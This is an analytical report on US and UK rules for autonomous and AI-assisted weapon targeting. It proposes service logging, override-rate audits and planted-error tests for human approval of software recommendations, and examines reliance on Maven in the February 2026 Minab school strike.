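The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, for which a person selects the targets. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the think tank CNAS, notes that the 2023 version added a requirement for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

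The directive calls for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. After a weapon enters service, officials must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that make more testing necessary. The interface requirements include no numbers, so the buyer has to turn "readily understandable" into a pass mark. A reasonable one would be that every trained operator can say what will happen after each order.

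The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should count as a weapon system too. The approval screen would then fall under the same rules as the missile, which seems sensible because a mistake with either can kill the same people.

The rules may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. A week later, in a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including cases that result from software's targeting recommendations. The 90 days ran out on September 3, but no replacement appears to be public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available to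 outsiders, and a supplier should ask the Pentagon which version applies. Congress has also been considering rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says their final passage is uncertain.

Britain's 2022 defense policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also says designers should make an AI system's output understandable to the relevant people. Like the American directive, it is general and leaves the buyer to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

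A change in military doctrine could make the tests out of date. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that unreleased American targeting guidance from April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems arrive, examiners will have to measure how often people stop a wrong action in time, as well as counting wrong approvals.

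### What to record in service

A test covers one version of the software, one set of crews and a few conditions, so the system's log should keep a record once it is in use. For each recommendation, the log should show when it appeared, what the user opened, what the user decided and when they decided it. It should also record the software version and the age of the data.

The average time per approval can mislead. An average of 25 seconds could include hundreds of two-second approvals, offset by a few very long ones. If the evidence takes at least eight seconds to read, the useful figure is the share of approvals that took less than eight seconds.

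The override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject, is harder to interpret. It may fall because the software has improved or because users have stopped checking. To tell which, the force needs to know how often the software is wrong. If an audit finds 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and users rejected only 30 in total, they must have accepted at least 70 wrong ones. They accepted more than 70 if any of the 30 they rejected were correct.

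Auditors should review a random sample of approved and rejected recommendations and judge each one before they see the software's label. If they look only at strikes that went wrong, they won't find the good advice that users turned down. Forces can also keep planting errors during service, but only in a simulator or on a system that can't pass an approved error to a weapon.

Software updates need particular attention because users may miss more mistakes with a more accurate version. Suppose the old version makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and users catch 80, so 20 get through. The new version makes only 50, but they are of an unfamiliar kind and users catch only 20, so 30 get through. For example, users who have learned to check for trucks in forests will check the wrong images if the new version misidentifies buses in towns.

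New Pentagon software rules, which took effect on September 8, 2026, cover part of this. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Development teams must also record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software. But a reviewer reading the code may not notice that a new label misleads operators, so a force should repeat the planted-error test after any update that changes the recommendations or the approval screen.

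It isn't clear how much of this monitoring happens. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Three of the ten project officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although Pentagon guidance encourages it. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. But the office that helps teach the guidance had filled only three of its ten authorized positions, so project teams may have trouble finding advice.

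According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies didn't fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and collecting user feedback repeatedly.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Pentagon investigated, but as of October 23 it hadn't published the inquiry and AI's role remained unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what is known about the inquiry's findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

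Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarizes Bloomberg's report, which puts the number of children killed at 123. Officials blamed faulty intelligence, old images and heavy reliance on AI. The order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalize targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some personnel had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

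The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images showed that the school now had a playground and separate entrances, and was walled off from the base. An analyst had reportedly noticed some of these changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

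Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This doesn't really contradict the officials, because Maven may have worked as designed while its users assumed it was running a check that it had never run. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack, Palantir built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. That suggests the check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked for it earlier.

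The accounts differ on how directly the software was involved. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express says the available reporting doesn't establish that AI decided by itself to attack a school. Both can be true, because software can recommend a target that people then approve.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission also reported on the strike and put the death toll at more than 150. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. Hindustan Times' account of the mission's report includes no finding about the software.

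If the officials are right, the main error was one of omission, because the staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was current. A test that plants only wrong labels wouldn't measure this kind of error. The examiner should also plant an old record that says "barracks" beside a recent image showing a playground, and check the log to see whether anyone opened the image.
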